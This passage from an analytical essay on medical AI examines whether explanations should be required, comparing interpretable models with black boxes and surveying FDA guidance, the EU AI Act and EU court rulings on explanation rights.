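This is a good reason not to treat one successful trial as permanent proof, but it gives little support for requiring explanations. A heat map would look the same at the clinic as in the emergency department, since the network has not changed. The remedy is to test the model again at each new site and after each change of equipment. Drugs also differ less from AI in this respect than Grote's argument requires. He acknowledges that philosophers dispute how far the results of drug trials carry over to new settings, and Cinà and colleagues list the familiar complaints that trials often enrol unrepresentative patients, do not reflect clinical practice and go out of date quickly.

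Cinà and colleagues use those complaints against the critics. They argue that because trials are slow and expensive, and most new drugs that enter them fail, it is unwise to start many trials of models whose workings are entirely unknown. Developers could first use explanations to discard clinically implausible models, they suggest. According to Grote, the developers of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead did something similar when they switched off individual inputs to see how the predictions changed. He considers this a useful check but no guarantee of stable performance. The simulation by Carriero and colleagues showed that discarding models that look implausible is also risky, because a strange-looking pattern may be correct.

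Cinà and colleagues also dispute the comparison with drugs, which are only one of medicine's tools. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that somebody has to recognise and control. They think AI is more like these machines than like a drug. That seems right, but a radiographer's training covers how the machine works in general, what can go wrong and how to spot it, not how the machine produced each image. The comparison with radiography supports training and information about known weaknesses, including the institutional explanations described earlier, more than a SHAP chart for every patient.

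Cinà and colleagues' best reply is that a regulator can require thorough testing of every model and decide separately whether a particular use also needs explanations. A program that reconstructs images in the background may need none, while a program that predicts complications may need them if doctors are supposed to evaluate the reasons for its predictions. Babic and colleagues could accept most of this, because they object only to making explanations a condition of sale. But Cinà and colleagues would let manufacturers choose an explanation method and ask them to justify the choice, whereas Babic and colleagues would not ask for an explanation method by default.

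Anyone who requires explanations will also have to test them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a systematic review, notes that a model could remain accurate at a new hospital while relying on different features of the image, so external validation should cover its explanations too. Few of the studies it reviewed included any external validation. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes using such changes as a warning. The safety records that England's health service already keeps for software would include explanations of each AI product, and staff would watch for changes in those explanations after release. He illustrates the scheme with a simulated sepsis alarm, so nobody yet knows whether the warnings would come early enough to be useful.

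### Whether oversight requires reasons

A second objection concerns the doctor's role. Grote argues that if a model has passed its trials but nobody can tell a doctor why it recommends a treatment, she can do little except defer to it. She cannot judge when to overrule it or discuss with the patient what the recommendation takes into account. Cinà and colleagues fear that clinicians would merely carry out interventions that someone else had proved effective. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular professionals, also starts from the premise that clinicians must be able to understand and verify the logic behind a model's predictions.

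Cinà and colleagues describe how this could work. Doctors already weigh conflicting evidence, such as a CT scan that appears to show an infected mass and blood tests that show no sign of infection. If an AI system reports an infection and its explanation lists the scan and the normal blood tests among the inputs that mattered, the doctor can weigh the explanation along with everything else she knows. She may also notice a pattern across several patients and report it, which makes her part of the system for detecting faults.

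A clinician's ability to judge a model's reasons depends on what she knows independently of the model. Grote distinguishes a model that acts as a peer, such as a second reader of mammograms, from one that vastly outperforms the clinician, such as a model that combines hundreds of measurements to predict kidney failure. A radiologist who disagrees with a mammography program can look at the image again, but a clinician who disagrees with the kidney model has no estimate of comparable quality to set against it. She has a greater need for the reasons behind the kidney model's prediction, but is less able to tell whether they are good.

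Oversight plausibly requires some access to reasons. But the reasons that help a clinician may concern the patient (a raised potassium level) or the model's reliability (it has never been right about patients on dialysis), and neither kind has to come from a post-hoc explanation. In the trials described earlier, heat maps and similar explanations rarely helped clinicians to reject bad advice. Requiring them for oversight could therefore make a hospital's AI look supervised when it isn't. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial by researchers in the field, recommends comparing users of the same AI with and without explanations.

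### Do interpretable models cost accuracy?

Interpretable models would avoid much of this dispute, because their calculations are also their explanations. DARPA assumed an inherent tension between performance and explainability when it announced its explainable AI programme in 2016, with decision trees easy to explain but less accurate than deep networks. Rudin calls it a myth that such a trade-off necessarily exists.

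Rudin's argument is strongest for structured data, in which each input already has a meaning, as in a table of diagnoses and laboratory results. She argues that different kinds of model often perform about equally well on such data once it is properly prepared. Readability can also improve accuracy. Suppose a scoring rule for sepsis subtracts points for a very high glucose level. A doctor who reads the rule will find this odd and may discover that one hospital recorded glucose in different units. The developers can then correct the records and retrain the model, making it more accurate. In a black box, the same mistake could stay hidden for years. Rudin and Joanna Radin would therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use a black box, and permit one in high-stakes decisions only if nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model.

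Interpretable models are harder to use for images. Grote observes that the studies in which AI first matched medical experts at reading images all used deep networks, and he doubts that regression models or decision trees could replace them. He calls these simple models "strongly" interpretable and distinguishes them from "moderately" interpretable ones, which keep a deep network but constrain part of it to be readable. One example is the BagNet, which scores each small patch of an image separately and adds up the scores, so a heat map of the patches shows exactly what each contributed to the total. BagNets came close to the best networks of their time on everyday photographs. A deep network still produces each patch's score, however, so a doctor can see how much a patch counted but not what the network recognised in it.

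Alina Barnett and colleagues, including Rudin, built a moderately interpretable model for mammograms. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions on some of the training images, because the edge of a lump helps distinguish cancer from harmless growths. The network learned typical examples of these edges, and training penalized it for relying on anything else. It compares each new lesion with the examples and shows the doctor the region it used and the examples that region resembles.

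Grote reports that radiologists estimating whether lesions were malignant reached an AUROC of 0.91, while the model reached roughly 0.84. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The radiologists would put such a pair in the wrong order 9% of the time and the model about 16% of the time. Grote describes the model as close to the radiologists, which is generous for an error rate nearly twice as high. The figures can't settle the dispute about accuracy, because that depends on how the model compares with a black box trained on the same images, which Grote considers unclear.

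He adds that nobody had shown that this design gives developers better control over a model or helps doctors make fewer mistakes. Comparing a case with typical examples also works best where doctors already know what to look for, and many diseases lack well-understood signs. He also questions the boundary between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. A component inside the network can highlight regions of the image, or a separate program can do so afterwards, and the first is not obviously always more faithful. One test is whether the highlighted region determines the answer. In a BagNet the patches determine it by construction, but the earlier experiments on attention in vision-language models showed that a built-in map can be unrelated to the regions that matter.

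Grote nevertheless prefers interpretable design. He cites evidence that the best scores in medical imaging partly reflect overfitting to particular benchmarks, so a slightly less accurate model might be more stable in real hospitals. If forced to choose, he would take a model whose behaviour people understand fairly well over one that performs brilliantly under some conditions but may go badly wrong under others. He presents this as a value judgement, but it also depends on the prediction that interpretable models will be more stable, which hospitals could test.

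### When a less accurate model could help patients more

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, use London's phrase against him, arguing that a preference for accurate black boxes can itself be a lethal prejudice, because an accurate output helps a patient only if a clinician responds to it well. People often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would improve results. This algorithm aversion is more common among experts, among people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque.

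The formula for team accuracy given earlier shows how the argument could work. Suppose a black box is right 92% of the time, and doctors follow 80% of its right advice and overrule half of its wrong advice. Together they are right in 0.92 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0.50 = 77.6% of cases. Now suppose an interpretable model is right only 88% of the time, but doctors follow 90% of its right advice and still overrule half of its wrong advice. Together they are right in 0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.50 = 85.2% of cases. Doctors would only have to follow 81.4% of the interpretable model's right advice to match the result with the black box. When doctors often ignore good advice, a modest gain in acceptance can make up for a modest loss of accuracy.

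The example depends entirely on doctors responding better to a model they can read. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard show that this is possible but cite no medical trial in which it happened. Grote mentions research in which people struggled to spot errors even in simple interpretable models, because they had too much information to take in. In the ultrasound experiment by Nicolson and colleagues, explanations that were part of the model's own calculation did not significantly improve anyone's reliance on it. If doctors accepted nearly all advice from either model, the accuracy of their decisions would differ by almost the full four points.

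Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard base part of their case on what clinicians want. In one study they cite, some pathologists thought an AI system should be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas, and one remarked that for this purpose "it doesn't have to be very accurate". Hatherley and colleagues argue that if enough clinicians refuse to use black boxes, developers have reason to build interpretable systems, even if the refusal is mere prejudice. That is sound advice for a developer, but a regulator might prefer to correct the prejudice, for example by publishing how well the black box performs.

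Neither London nor his critics can therefore settle the matter in general. A hospital that has both kinds of model can compare the decisions its own doctors make with each. Babic and colleagues recommend this test for any device, and an interpretable model has to pass it too.

### Scarce treatments

Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about who gets a scarce treatment. To allocate dialysis machines, for example, they would use an interpretable model from the start and accept some loss of accuracy for the sake of procedural fairness.

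The two groups of patients can reasonably demand different things. A patient whose heart rhythm is being checked by a program wants the right answer, and nobody else loses if she gets it. Dialysis patients compete for machines, so each has an interest in the rule as well as the result. Suppose the hospital sets priority by points, giving four for severe kidney damage, two for a good chance of recovery and one for every month of waiting. A patient who ranks eleventh for ten machines can check her points, challenge an error and argue in public that waiting time should count for more. With a black box, she would learn only that ten other people had higher scores. A post-hoc explanation would not solve this problem, because it could not show her in advance that the same rule would apply to everybody.

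A readable rule can still be unfair. Yoon and colleagues warn that even relatively simple algorithms can contain prejudices that take considerable expertise to find. If Black patients in the example had reached a specialist later than white patients with the same disease, giving points for months on the waiting list would put them at a disadvantage, even though the rule was public. Publishing the rule lets people object to it, but the hospital still has to compare the rule's results for different groups.

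### What the United States requires

Neither American nor European law requires SHAP charts, heat maps or any other specific post-hoc method for the sale of medical AI. Both require information for users, but they differ on when that information must include something like reasons.

In the United States, explanations matter most in deciding whether the FDA has authority over a program. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. One condition for this exemption, as quoted by Yoon and colleagues, is that a health professional can "independently review the basis for each recommendation" and so need not rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images. A chest X-ray program like CheXNet therefore counts as a device however good its explanations are, while a program that suggests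 drugs based on health records may be exempt.

The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, describes what would allow such a review. It recommends that software or its labelling include a plain-language description for clinicians of the methods and data behind the recommendations and how the developers validated them, along with the patient information relevant to the case. A chart of feature attributions might form part of this, but it would hardly be enough alone, because it does not justify the recommendation. Yoon and colleagues noted in 2021 that the statute leaves open whether a partial understanding is sufficient.

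Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to ask for tests instead of explanations. The Cures Act does almost the reverse, since software whose basis a clinician can review may avoid the FDA's examination. Yoon and colleagues infer that responsibility shifts from the developer to the clinician. They describe a lawsuit over a young woman who died after her doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs that a decision-support program had recommended, although the combination was unsafe for her. A court at first ruled for both the doctor and the software company, partly because it thought the medical expert knew too little about programming. An appeal succeeded on the ground that the doctor stands between the product and the patient and has a duty to use judgement.

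For AI that does count as a device, the FDA looks mainly at performance. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the agency recommends that manufacturers report how well a model performs, including in relevant subgroups of patients, and tell users about its inputs, outputs and known limitations. It also recommends plans for monitoring the model after release. The draft does not require a post-hoc explanation as a condition of marketing. Guidance of this sort is not legally binding on manufacturers.

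### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software. Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, foreseeable risks and performance for particular groups. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, remain alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly and overrule it. The article mentions available interpretation tools as something to take into account.

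This wording does not oblige a manufacturer to add a heat map. It leaves open whether good instructions are enough for a doctor to interpret a bare score of 0.08. A manufacturer whose heat map misleads users would not clearly have complied, because the duty is to enable correct interpretation.

Article 86 gives individuals a limited right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on one of the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage and for assessing eligibility for public healthcare services, but not ordinary diagnostic devices. The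 right therefore roughly covers the decisions for which Babic and colleagues thought reasons mattered most, those about allocating care, but it does not require an interpretable model.

The Act's timetable is under revision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, and the table shows the latest dates.

| | Date in the 2024 text | Latest date in the Commission's proposal |
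|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, AI in medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 13 and 14, Annex III systems such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | No change |

On either timetable, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind the makers of AI medical devices in December 2026. Whether they apply to triage software by then depends on the timetable, so a hospital that uses it needs to check the Act's current consolidated text. The proposal would postpone the chapter containing the rules that define high-risk systems. Article 86 is outside that chapter, but lawyers could argue about how much effect its right to an explanation has before those rules apply.

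European data protection law already goes further for fully automated decisions. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in using her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which weighs that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

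The ruling covers only decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement, and it is not about medicine. A radiologist who reads a scan and considers a program's score makes her own decision. But the Court had already held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. A hospital whose nurses almost always follow a triage score might therefore come under the same rule.

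Of these texts, the ruling comes closest to requiring a post-hoc explanation of a black box. But many such explanations would fail its standard, because it requires the principles that were actually applied. A hospital could rerun its triage model with a patient's oxygen level changed and tell him truthfully that a reading of 91% instead of 95% would have moved him to the urgent group. A fluent paragraph from a language model about why his symptoms seemed mild would not satisfy the Court if it was unrelated to how the triage model produced the score.
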